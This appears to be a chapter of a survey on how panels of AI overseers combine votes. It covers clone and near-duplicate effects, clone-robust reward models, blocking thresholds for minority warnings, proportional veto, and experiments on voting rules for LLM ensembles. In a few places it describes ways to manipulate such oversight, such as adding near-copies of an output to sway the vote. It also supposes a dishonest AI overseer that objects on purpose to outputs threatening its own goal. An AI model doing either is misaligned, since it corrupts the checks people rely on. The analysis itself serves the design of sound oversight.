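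Approval voting resists copying if each overseer applies a fixed standard, such as "approve every solution with no errors". An overseer that approves a solution will then also approve an equally good copy, and its approvals of other solutions will not change. Tideman points out that if no voter distinguishes between the copies, adding more of them does not affect whether one of them is among the winners.

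Telling overseers to approve their top two outputs removes this protection. Suppose five overseers rank three outputs in the order B, A, D and four rank them A, D, B. A wins with nine approvals, while B has five and D has four. If the supplier adds C, a copy that everyone ranks just below B, the five overseers approve B and C instead of B and A. A falls to four approvals, and B and C tie for first with five each.

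Having overseers approve every answer they rate above average has a similar weakness. An overseer that rates three answers 10, 4 and 0 approves only the first, because the average is about 4.7. Adding a near-duplicate of the worst answer, also rated 0, lowers the average to 3.5, so the overseer now approves the answer rated 4 as well.

Even a fixed standard doesn't protect against random errors. If a wrong answer has a 10% chance of getting every overseer's approval, and the panel's errors are independent across copies, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight copies gets unanimous approval. Errors on near-identical texts are probably correlated, which would make the chance lower than 57%.

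### When outputs are almost clones

Tideman's definition is strict, since two outputs stop being clones if even one overseer ranks another output between them. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who separate them. He proves that with four or more candidates, IRV, ranked pairs and Schulze can all fail to be independent of near-clones, even when that share is tiny. In one example under IRV, A wins when both A and its near-clone B are on the ballot, but D wins if either is removed.

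The smallest version of this example has nine voters, and four of them separate A from B, so the two are hardly near-clones. The share of voters who separate them can be small only in a larger electorate. A small panel may still fail in other ways, so Delemazure also tested the rules on real ballots. In one collection of 2,581 votes, five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written from the group's opinions. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of these votes, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. They appeared in none of the 1,070 Scottish elections he examined.

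The table shows the share of pairs for which each rule passed Delemazure's test. If a candidate outside the pair won, that candidate had to still win after either member of the pair was removed. If a member of the pair won, the other member had to win once the winner was removed. Near-clones are pairs that at most a fifth of voters separated.

| Rule | Statements, exact clones | Statements, near-clones | Scottish elections, near-clones |
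|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 84% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% | 84% |

This test is demanding, because a near-clone may be slightly worse than the winner and not deserve to replace it. A weaker test requires only that one of the two can be removed without changing the winner. All four rules passed it for at least 92% of near-clones among the statements. Condorcet methods always pass the weaker test when there is a Condorcet winner, because at least one of the pair is a loser, and removing a loser doesn't change the Condorcet winner.

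Of these data, the statements most resemble an AI panel's task, since a language model wrote several answers to one question and only five voters ranked them. The results suggest that IRV and ranked pairs still protect against imperfect copies better than Borda and plurality do, but no longer completely.

### Copies in reward learning

Copies can also distort a reward model, because the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three responses and three types of rater. The table shows how often each response wins a comparison, counting a comparison with itself or an exact copy as 0.50.

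| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Total with a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

A has the highest fitted reward at first. Adding an exact copy of C then moves B into first place, because B does better against C than A does. A, B and the raters' preferences haven't changed.

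Procaccia and colleagues want a reward model to be robust to approximate clones. Adding a near-duplicate of an existing response should barely change the existing rewards, and the two similar responses should get almost the same reward. Formally, for any permitted change δ there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ, and the two responses' rewards differ by at most δ.

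Their method represents each response as a point in a space of features, usually an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. The weight w(x) of response x is the share of the whole space that lies closer to x than to any other response in the data. Training then minimises

−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where the first sum covers every ordered pair, P(x, y) is the share of raters who prefer x to y, and the λ term keeps the rewards from becoming too large.

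For example, if three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) reduces that response's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy about 0.395. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The original and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42, up from 0.375 for the original alone, and this increase shrinks to zero as the copy moves closer to the original.

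The fitted rewards now follow a weighted Borda score, in which beating a response counts in proportion to that response's weight. If A, B and C start with equal weights and C's weight is split between C and its copy, A stays ahead of B, 0.53 to 0.50.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if each rater's reward changes smoothly with distance in the feature space and the data give the true win rate for every pair of responses. Both assumptions can fail. Changing one digit in a drug dose may barely change a response's embedding but make the response dangerous. And when a language model writes new responses for each comparison, each response may appear only once, too few times to measure its win rates. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first to get more comparisons per group.

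The developer must also decide which region counts as the whole space. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on this choice, the embedding and the distance measure. A strange answer far from all the others could get a large weight just because few responses are near it, and beating that answer would then count for a lot.

Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of rater. One dataset had 1,000 comparisons of descriptions about food, art or romance. A second dataset of the same size also included descriptions about restaurants, which were near-copies of the food descriptions. With standard training, adding the restaurant descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. The rewards hardly changed with weighted training. The experiment used one prompt and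 preferences chosen to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how often near-copies distort real reward models.

Copies may matter in another way when a reward model has limited flexibility. Hollender and Kraiczy describe such a model as having a limited capacity to tell responses apart, which training uses mostly for the most common kinds of difference. Many copies of the same two answers would make the difference between them more common, leaving less capacity for other distinctions.

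Nash learning only partly protects against near-duplicates. Its target, maximal lotteries, is independent of exact clones, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery no matter how similar they are. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found more encouraging results for ranking models when it added up to 1,000 near-duplicate adversarial prompts to an evaluation. Elo ratings, which score models from pairwise contests, became increasingly skewed, but ratings based on a game's equilibrium degraded only gradually.

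### Removing duplicates before the vote

The simplest remedy is to delete copies before the panel sees them, which works well for exact copies and saves judging effort. Procaccia and colleagues note that merging the data for identical responses would make standard reward learning independent of exact clones, but that preprocessing cannot provide their guarantee for near-copies.

To handle near-copies, a developer usually has to set a similarity threshold, and any threshold treats two almost equal distances differently. The result can also depend on which answer the developer checks first. Suppose it deletes any answer within 0.10 of one it has already kept, and three answers lie along a line at 0, 0.08 and 0.16. It keeps two answers if it starts from either end, but only one if it starts from the middle. A supplier who knows the threshold can also make copies just different enough that they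 all count in full.

A loose threshold for near-duplicates can remove the correct answer. Two proofs may differ by one sign, and only one may be correct. If the developer keeps whichever came first, the overseers may never see the correct proof. Grouping mathematics solutions by their final answer avoids some of these errors, but it puts sound arguments together with flawed ones that reach the same answer. Open-ended responses have no final answer to group by.

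If clones are identified from the ballots instead of the text, a small change in the votes can determine whether they are eliminated. Tideman considered a rule that first eliminates all but one of each group of clones, but rejected it for this reason. On a panel of nine, one overseer could prevent the elimination by ranking another answer between two copies.

Sharing weight among similar items avoids a sudden cutoff between duplicates and non-duplicates. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) develops a general theory of such weights for combining benchmarks and other collections that may contain redundant items. The weights must change continuously as items become more or less similar. But they still depend on a measure of similarity, which may miss the one word that makes an answer wrong.

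A developer who removes copies may want to record how many there were. When a model reaches the same answer in six of eight independent samples, that agreement may be evidence that the answer is correct. The developer can test this on problems with known answers and then choose how much weight to give the agreement. If the copies are left in, Borda would reward them and plurality would penalise them, whether or not the agreement is evidence of correctness.

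## How can a minority's warning survive the vote?

A wrong answer can appear in six of eight samples and satisfy seven of nine overseers. If the other two overseers have spotted the error, the panel has the information it needs to reject the answer, but most voting rules will still select it.

Two overseers may also disagree with the other seven because they have different values, such as a preference for a gentler tone. The question is then how much influence two-ninths of the panel should have. A warning about a dangerous instruction, however, is either right or wrong, and somebody can check it. If it is right, the number of overseers who missed the danger hardly matters.

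Rankings don't show why an overseer placed an answer last. An overseer that ranks an answer last for being wordy submits the same ballot as one that ranks it last for recommending a lethal dose. A developer who wants to hear warnings should collect them separately, for example by asking each overseer whether the answer could cause serious harm, and why.

### What a bloc of two can do under each rule

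Suppose nine overseers judge five outputs. Seven rank them ABCDE, and two rank them BCDEA because they consider A unacceptable.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 7, B 2 | A |
| Instant-runoff | A has a majority in the first round | A |
| Every Condorcet method | A beats each of the others 7–2 | A |
| Approval, one output each | A 7, B 2 | A |
| Approval, two outputs each | B 9, A 7, C 2 | B |
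| Borda | B 29, A 28 | B |

Plurality, IRV and Condorcet methods satisfy the majority criterion, so they select A no matter how the two overseers rank it. Borda and approval can select B because all nine overseers rank it first or second.

But the two overseers depend on the other seven for this result. If the seven rank the outputs ACDEB instead, Borda selects A by 28 points to C's 27. With the original rankings but only the first four outputs, A would also have won, by 21 points to B's 20. Under approval, if the seven all approve A, B wins outright only if at least six of them approve B too. Borda and approval tend to favour widely acceptable outputs, but neither guarantees a minority any protection. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) points out that Borda maximises the average rank regardless of how many voters get their worst outcome.

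### How many warnings should block an output?

At a release gate, a developer can set a blocking threshold, which is the number of objections needed to stop an output. Suppose each of nine overseers notices a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time and wrongly objects to 5% of harmless outputs. If they err independently, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of them object:

Σ C(9, j) pʲ (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ, summing over j from k to 9,

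where p is 0.3 for a flawed output and 0.05 for a harmless one.

| Objections needed | Flawed outputs stopped | Harmless outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one may block) | 96% | 37% |
| 2 | 80% | 7% |
| 3 | 54% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 27% | 0.06% |
| 5 (majority) | 10% | 0.003% |

A majority vote catches fewer flaws than a single overseer would, because five overseers are unlikely to all notice a flaw that each usually misses. Letting any one overseer block an output catches nearly every flaw but also stops more than a third of harmless outputs.

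The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a needless stop. Suppose one output in 100 is flawed. Raising the threshold from one objection to two avoids about 30 needless stops per 100 outputs but misses about 0.16 more flaws. This is worthwhile if a missed flaw does less than 190 times as much harm as a needless stop. Raising the threshold again, to three, is worthwhile only if a missed flaw does less than about 23 times as much harm. Two objections is therefore the best threshold when a missed flaw is between about 23 and 190 times as harmful as a needless stop.

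False alarms can also stop an AI agent from finishing harmless tasks if it needs approval for every step. If any one overseer can block a step, a harmless 20-step task has about a 0.01% chance of being approved all the way through, assuming errors are independent between steps. The chance rises to 23% if two overseers must object to block a step, and to 85% if three must.

Letting any one overseer block also gives the strictest overseer the most power. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether answers met individual requirements. Gemini was the strictest. Gemini and Claude agreed that answers failed 36.5% of the requirements and disagreed on another 22.1%, so answers would have failed 58.6% if either judge could block. The benchmark used the majority verdict of the three judges to reduce the effect of any one judge's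 strictness.

A faulty overseer that objects to everything would stop every output if one objection were enough. A higher threshold helps, but the faulty overseer always supplies one of the required objections. In the panel of nine, it would raise the share of harmless outputs stopped from 7% to 34% with a threshold of two, and from 0.8% to 6% with a threshold of three. A dishonest overseer could do the same on purpose, and only to outputs that threaten its goal. An overseer that never objects does much less harm when one objection is enough, because the other eight would still catch 94% of flaws.

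### What changes when overseers miss the same flaws

Overseers that share training data may notice the same flaws and miss the same ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) accounts for this overlap with a beta-binomial model. The model draws each output's chance of a correct vote from a beta distribution with mean p, rather than using p for every output. Each judge then votes correctly with that chance, independently of the others. The distribution's parameters are p(1/ρ − 1) and (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1), where ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. The judges are almost independent when ρ is close to 0 and nearly always vote alike when it is close to 1.

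Yang and colleagues tested the model on majority votes among repeated samples from one language model. Predictions that assumed independence had a median error of 7.8 percentage points on one dataset and 9.3 on another. The beta-binomial model reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4. Applying the model to the panel of nine, with p as the chance of an objection, gives the following figures:

| Objections needed | Flawed stopped, ρ = 0.4 | Harmless stopped, ρ = 0.4 | Flawed stopped, ρ = 0.7 | Harmless stopped, ρ = 0.7 |
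|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 16% | 48% | 9% |
| 2 | 53% | 10% | 41% | 7% |
| 3 | 42% | 7% | 36% | 6% |
| 5 | 26% | 3% | 29% | 5% |

Nine overseers with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to about two independent ones, roughly what Kohli found for nine language models. Yang and colleagues typically measured correlations around 0.7 for repeated samples from MiniMax models, and above 0.9 for small Qwen3 models.

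Correlation between overseers makes the choice of threshold matter less. Compared with independent overseers, a correlated panel catches fewer flaws when any one overseer can block, and more when blocking takes a majority. But the panel becomes less useful overall. Independent overseers can catch 80% of flaws while stopping 7% of harmless outputs, whereas a panel with a correlation of 0.4 catches only 42% at the same false-alarm rate. The developer may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of overseer than from adjusting the threshold.

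*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used real judgments to test how many votes should be enough to block an output. Fourteen language models checked AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of invalid feedback. Letting any four judges block feedback raised this to 30.9%, and 95.5% of valid feedback was still accepted.

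If 14 independent judges each caught 25% of invalid feedback, a majority would catch about 4% and a threshold of four would catch about 48%. The real results are much closer together, as they would be if the judges' errors were correlated. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so it may work less well on new data. A developer would need its own labelled examples to set a threshold.

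Their experiment also shows that the way a panel treats missing replies matters. At first, 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unreadable. This badly distorted the majority vote but hardly affected the threshold of four, because a missing verdict did not count as an objection. That is an advantage when estimating how often a model gives valid feedback. At a release gate, however, an overseer whose software has crashed would be counted as having no objection to any output, so the developer should replace missing votes before releasing an output.

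### When to ask a human

An objection can send an output to a human instead of blocking it permanently, which makes a low threshold more practical. Suppose nine independent overseers judge 1,000 outputs, ten of which are flawed. Sending a human every output with at least one objection means about 376 reviews, which include nearly all the flawed outputs. Requiring two objections reduces this to about 79 reviews, which include eight of the ten. A developer who has capacity for only the smaller number could still review an output with a lone objection if the objection gives evidence a human can check quickly, such as an input that crashes the program.

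*LLM-FACETS* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, treats a high standard deviation among judges' scores as a sign that a case is contested. This can help decide which cases a human should review, but the standard deviation doesn't show the direction of the disagreement. It is the same for eight 5s and one 1 as for eight 1s and one 5, yet only the first set might contain a warning that the majority missed.

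The toolkit also looks for outliers to identify rogue judges. But an overseer that is the only one to notice a danger would also be an outlier, and a trimmed mean, which drops extreme scores, would discard its warning. The developer should therefore judge an overseer by its record. One that objects to half of all outputs is probably faulty, but a rare objection from an overseer that is usually right deserves attention even if no other overseer agrees.

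The developer could also show the warning to the other overseers and ask them to vote again. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges argue for up to three rounds about which of two responses was better. When they paired their weakest judge with a much stronger one, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. But their software counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for the first response and did not record how often this happened. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from judges giving readable answers in later rounds rather than from persuasion.

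### Moulin's proportional veto

When a minority disagrees because it has different values, there may be no error for a human to confirm. Ianovski and Kondratev give an example in which 60 people rank three options A, B, C from best to worst and 40 rank them B, C, A, so a majority vote selects A whatever the options are. If the options are meeting times, B is probably best, because nearly everyone can attend. If they are government budgets, choosing A would sacrifice the interests of almost half the population.

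In 1978, Dennis Mueller proposed letting each voter in turn strike out one option. Nobody then gets their worst outcome, but the procedure requires exactly one more option than there are voters. Hervé Moulin's proportional veto, from 1981, works for any number of options. With m outputs and n overseers, a group of t overseers may strike out

⌈mt/n⌉ − 1

outputs, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The 40 people in the example can strike out one option, since ⌈1.2⌉ − 1 = 1, and they choose A. The other 60 can also strike out one, and they choose C, leaving B.

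On a panel of nine, groups have the following number of strikes:

| Overseers in the group | 3 outputs | 5 outputs | 8 outputs | 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A group blocks output x if its members all prefer the same set of outputs to x and have enough strikes to remove everything outside that set. A group with only one strike can block x only if all its members rank x last. The outputs that no group blocks form the proportional veto core.

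In the panel with five outputs, the two overseers who dislike A can block it, and B is the only output left in the core. If the other seven overseers rank B last, they can block B, but the first two can still block A. The core then contains only C, which all nine overseers rank second. Unlike Borda, the proportional veto protects the two overseers from A in both cases.

Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one output, so the procedure cannot veto every option. This depends on a group's members agreeing about which outputs are better. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows that without that condition, every candidate can be vetoed. If two voters rank three candidates ABC and CBA, each can veto their last choice. Together they could also veto B, because the first voter prefers A to it and the second prefers C, and no candidate would remain.

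The core often contains several outputs. In Ianovski and Kondratev's simulations with nine voters, eight candidates and random rankings, it contained 60% of the candidates on average. The developer could apply another voting rule to these outputs, or use Ianovski and Kondratev's own method, called veto by consumption. Every output starts with a capacity of 1. Each overseer uses up the capacity of its lowest-ranked remaining output, all at the same constant rate, and the last output with capacity left wins. In the original example, the seven use up E, D and C in turn and then start on B, while the two use up A more slowly. A runs out when B still has half its capacity, so B wins.

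Some developers may think this gives a minority too much power. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) defines a family of rules that balance minority protection against overall quality. The rules give each output a weight equal to its share of the top-k places across all ballots, so popular outputs are harder to block. In the example, two overseers can block A when k is 4 or 5, but not when k is 3 or less.

The proportional veto gives little protection to warnings. On a panel of nine with only two options, such as "release" and "hold", a group needs five members to strike one out, which is majority rule. A lone overseer can strike out an output only when there are at least ten. Duplicated errors are also hard to remove. If six of eight samples contain the same error, a group needs seven members to remove all six, and two overseers can remove only one.

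Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that counting duplicates can be right when the aim is common ground. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters treat the neutral statements as interchangeable, a rule that counts duplicates as one option (independence of clones) reduces the choice to two options, and a slight majority can select the insult. Under the proportional veto, even a small group can block the insult, because the insult makes up only 1% of the statements. Counting duplicates is fair only if the model's output reasonably measures how much influence each statement deserves.

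Chooi and colleagues tested several rules on statements and preferences that ChatGPT generated for 100 fictional people. They applied each rule to a sample of 20 people and 20 statements, then checked whether groups in the full set could block its choice. Schulze and plurality sometimes selected statements that sizeable groups could block, but choosing from the core of the sample did better. The preferences were simulated, so the experiment does not show that real people would regard the results as common ground.

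### Protecting minorities in training

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) gives minorities more influence by changing who votes. Its system learns to predict how each rater would label a new comment. A developer sets the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example by reserving six seats for women, and the system repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters and combines their predicted votes. The jury can also change with the subject, so that comments about a religion go to a jury with more members of that religion.

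On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, this system's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black raters, the average error was 0.65, compared with 1.12. Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 online moderators to design juries and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries gave non-White raters 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data, and changed 14% of the classifications. Reserved seats guarantee that a minority is represented on the jury, but the other members can still outvote it.

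A developer could similarly reserve seats on an AI panel for overseers with relevant expertise, such as two security specialists whenever an output contains code. This would make it more likely that an overseer notices a flaw, but the others could still outvote its warning unless a few votes are enough to block the output.

Maximin reward learning evaluates a model by how well it serves the worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first divides raters into groups by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting the reward models, and repeating. It then trains the language model to increase the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

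Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. With equal groups, GPT-4 rated the answers of a model given maximin training above the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's, compared with 56% and 52% for a model trained with a single reward model.

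Maximin can require a large sacrifice for a small gain. Suppose seven overseers value A at 10 and B at 6, while two value A at 4 and B at 5. Maximin selects B, so the two overseers gain one point each and the other seven lose four points each. The result also depends on comparing reward levels between groups, and pairwise choices do not reveal those levels. If we add 3 to both of the minority's values, its choices stay the same but maximin selects A.

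Proportional alignment instead gives each group influence in proportion to its size. To do this, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, have the model choose its output at random. For each output, they calculate the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative and take the smallest of these shares. The output's probability is proportional to that smallest share. In the example with seven overseers who rank the outputs ABCDE and two who rank them BCDEA, the smallest share is 7/9 for A, 2/9 for B and zero for the others. The model therefore gives A 78% of the time and B 22%.

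This method needs no information about who belongs to which group, but pairwise choices do not always show exactly how many raters put each response first. Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can both guarantee every group some share of the probability and always select the Condorcet winner with certainty. They add a setting that gradually moves the method from proportionality towards minimax. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, full proportionality gave every group at least 49% of its proportional share, and the method's choices beat a random film 60% of the time. At the minimax end, its choices beat a random film 78% of the time, but at least one group got nothing.

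Tests on a small language model gave mixed results. When groups of raters preferred different writing styles, the group furthest below its proportional share received 50% of that share, compared with 38% under DPO. When they preferred different levels of expertise, the figures were 14% and 13%. Randomising would also handle warnings poorly, because if A contained a dangerous error that only two overseers had noticed, the model would still give A 78% of the time.

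A single response to a controversial question may be able to represent several groups. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a voting rule that selects several answers, then presenting them in one list. Users would then see the minority's view every time.

### Schulze and written critiques in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, lets minorities change the output before the final vote. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of about five. Each participant privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then wrote possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them.

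The system applied the Schulze method to the predicted rankings. Chooi and colleagues explain that it held several of these simulated elections, each among 16 statements, to produce four finalists. The participants ranked the finalists themselves, and the system used the Schulze method again to select the winner. Each participant then critiqued the winning statement, the system used the critiques to write new statements, and the group voted again.

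Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. In three further sets of groups, they preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked the newer version, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some revised statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked those statements lower than the ones that used the critiques.

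To measure minority influence, the researchers converted opinions and statements into embeddings and estimated how much each opinion contributed to the winning statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities more than proportional weight. The extra influence therefore appeared after the critiques, even though the voting rule was the same in both rounds. But embedding similarity is an indirect measure, and outside raters who compared the machine's statements with the human mediators' found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view.

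Chooi and colleagues object that these results are only averages. Schulze is a Condorcet method, so a slight majority can always override the minority in a particular group. They propose replacing Schulze with a rule that selects from the proportional veto core. Critics discussed in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also question whether a system should aim for consensus at all. People may endorse a vague statement that leaves out their strongest objection. The review therefore argues that participants must be able to trace and contest how the system represents them.

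On a panel of AI overseers, a model could use the critique step to revise an answer, whether two overseers had noticed a flaw or only preferred a gentler tone. The panel would still need a blocking rule in case the model ignored the warning or introduced a new flaw.

### Who defines the groups?

Jury learning can reserve seats only for groups labeled in the data. The moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study could choose jurors by race, gender and political affiliation, but not by disability. Maximin learning can infer groups from raters' choices, but the developer must decide how many to look for. If there are three groups and the developer asks for two, the method may merge the smallest into one of the others.

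The proportional veto avoids this problem by protecting any group whose members agree. But a group's veto power depends on its share of the panel, and the developer chooses who is on the panel. Suppose two of nine overseers are copies of one model, and the developer adds two more copies. With eight outputs to choose from, the copies can now veto two instead of one, although the new copies add no new point of view.

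Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing human raters the way organisers select a representative citizens' assembly, or letting the people affected elect representatives. A panel of AI models has no obvious population to represent, so its developer has to justify the choice of models in some other way. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a given decision. If replacing one overseer with another reasonable choice would reverse the panel's decision, a human should probably review the output.

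## What happened when experiments changed only the voting rule?

An experimenter can isolate the effect of a voting rule by collecting one set of ballots and counting it under several rules. If each rule uses its own kind of ballot, the change in ballot may also change the models' judgments, and the comparison would mix the two effects.

### Six rules on the same ballots

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, reviewed 52 systems in which several language models work together. Most of the systems either let one model decide or used plurality, and the researchers found none that voted by any other rule. They then tested eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4, by having ten copies of each model independently rank all the answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted the same rankings under six voting rules.

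One of the six, Bucklin, has not appeared in earlier sections. It selects the answer that more than half of the ballots rank first. If there is none, it adds second-place rankings to the count, then third-place rankings, and so on until an answer has a majority. The baseline was the first choice on one randomly drawn ballot. The table averages the eight models' accuracy on two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science.

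| Rule | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random ballot | 64.4% | 35.1% | 80.9% |
| Plurality | 66.6% | 36.1% | 82.5% |
| Bucklin | 66.5% | 36.3% | 82.2% |
| Borda | 66.4% | 36.5% | 82.1% |
| IRV | 66.5% | 36.2% | 82.5% |
| Minimax | 66.4% | 36.3% | 82.4% |
| Ranked pairs | 66.5% | 36.5% | 82.4% |

Across all three tests, the six rules averaged between 61.6% and 61.8%, compared with 60.1% for a random ballot. Voting therefore raised the average by about 1.6 percentage points, and the choice of rule changed it by less than 0.2 points.

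The gaps were larger for some individual models, but no rule was consistently best. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and test, the best and worst rules were at most one percentage point apart. The largest gap was on MMLU-Pro, where Llama 3 8B scored 24.5% under Borda and 22.2% under plurality. On ARC-Challenge, the same model scored 70.0% under Borda and 71.6% under IRV.

The rules agreed so closely partly because the panels consisted of copies. The five voting rules other than Borda satisfy the majority criterion, so they can differ only on questions where no answer is ranked first on more than half of the ballots. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which gives the copies more ways to split, and three of the four largest gaps were on that test.

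The rules differed more in how they ordered the remaining answers. Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the correct answer was among the panel's top two or three, and plurality did comparatively badly. Borda and ranked pairs were among the best at ranking wrong answers at the bottom. A panel that discards weak outputs before a second round of judging might therefore benefit from Borda or ranked pairs, even if plurality is just as good at choosing the winner.

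### Replacing single answers with rankings

Researchers often improve a model's accuracy by asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025) instead had the model rank the possible answers each time. It combined eight rankings per question using IRV, Borda or mean reciprocal rank, which gives an answer 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on.

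The experiments covered ten models and six sets of questions. Averaged across all models and question sets, the usual method scored 68.3%, Borda 70.5%, IRV 70.9% and mean reciprocal rank 71.0%. The improvement was much larger for weaker models. IRV raised GPT-3.5's average from 71.4% to 76.3%, mostly through gains on unscrambling words and working out dates. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's average only from 86.9% to 87.4%.

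This comparison changed the ballots as well as the rule, because the usual method used separate responses that each gave one answer. Asking for rankings did not consistently improve accuracy on its own. When Wang and colleagues took the first choice from a single ranked response, accuracy on WikiData, a set of factual questions, was lower than with an ordinary response. But with several responses, the new method beat the usual one on WikiData even when each response listed only one answer. All three rules are equivalent to plurality in that case, so the gain there cannot have come from lower ranks.

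The comparison among IRV, Borda and mean reciprocal rank is cleaner because all three used the same rankings. Borda had the lowest average of the three for all ten models, on average 0.4 points below IRV. This consistency suggests a small but real disadvantage on these questions. However, the ten models answered the same questions, so their results are not ten independent tests.

A fourth rule, approval voting, did worse. Wang and colleagues turned each ranking into an approval ballot by approving its top two answers. For the four models they tested this way, average accuracy was 1.6 to 3.2 points lower than under IRV, the largest consistent effect of a counting rule in these experiments. When only one answer is correct, approving two hides which one the model ranked first. If all eight responses rank A first and B second, A and B get eight votes each, and the panel's unanimous preference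 for A is lost. Approval might do better if the models could choose how many answers to approve.

One of the questions shows how close these counts can be. It asked what people do when they dance just for fun, and the correct option was D, "move around". The eight responses were:

| Number of responses | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, E, D, C, B |
| 1 | A, D, E, C, B |
| 2 | D, E, A, C, B |
| 2 | E, D, A, C, B |
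| 1 | B, D, E, C, A |

Plurality selects A, "falling down", which three responses ranked first. D and E both beat A by five to three, but they tie with each other head-to-head and on Borda points, so Borda and the Condorcet methods need a tie-break. IRV selects D because the one response that ranked B first put D second. If that response had swapped D and E, IRV would have selected E.

### When the panel ranks models

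Some panels must produce a whole ranking instead of a single winner. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic each ranked all six models' answers to each question. The answers were anonymous and shown in random order. The paper counted these ballots under eight methods and compared each resulting ranking with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's pairwise votes. The table gives the average correlation for six of the methods. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and a negative number means the orders tend to be opposite.

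| Method | MMLU, 114 questions | GPQA, 50 | Following instructions, 100 | Creative writing, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Dodgson | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Kendall | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Copeland | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Borda | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| IRV | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.11 |

GPQA is a set of difficult questions that require reasoning. Dodgson's method ranks an output higher if it needs fewer swaps of neighbouring outputs on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Kendall aggregation chooses the ranking with the highest total rank correlation with the ballots.

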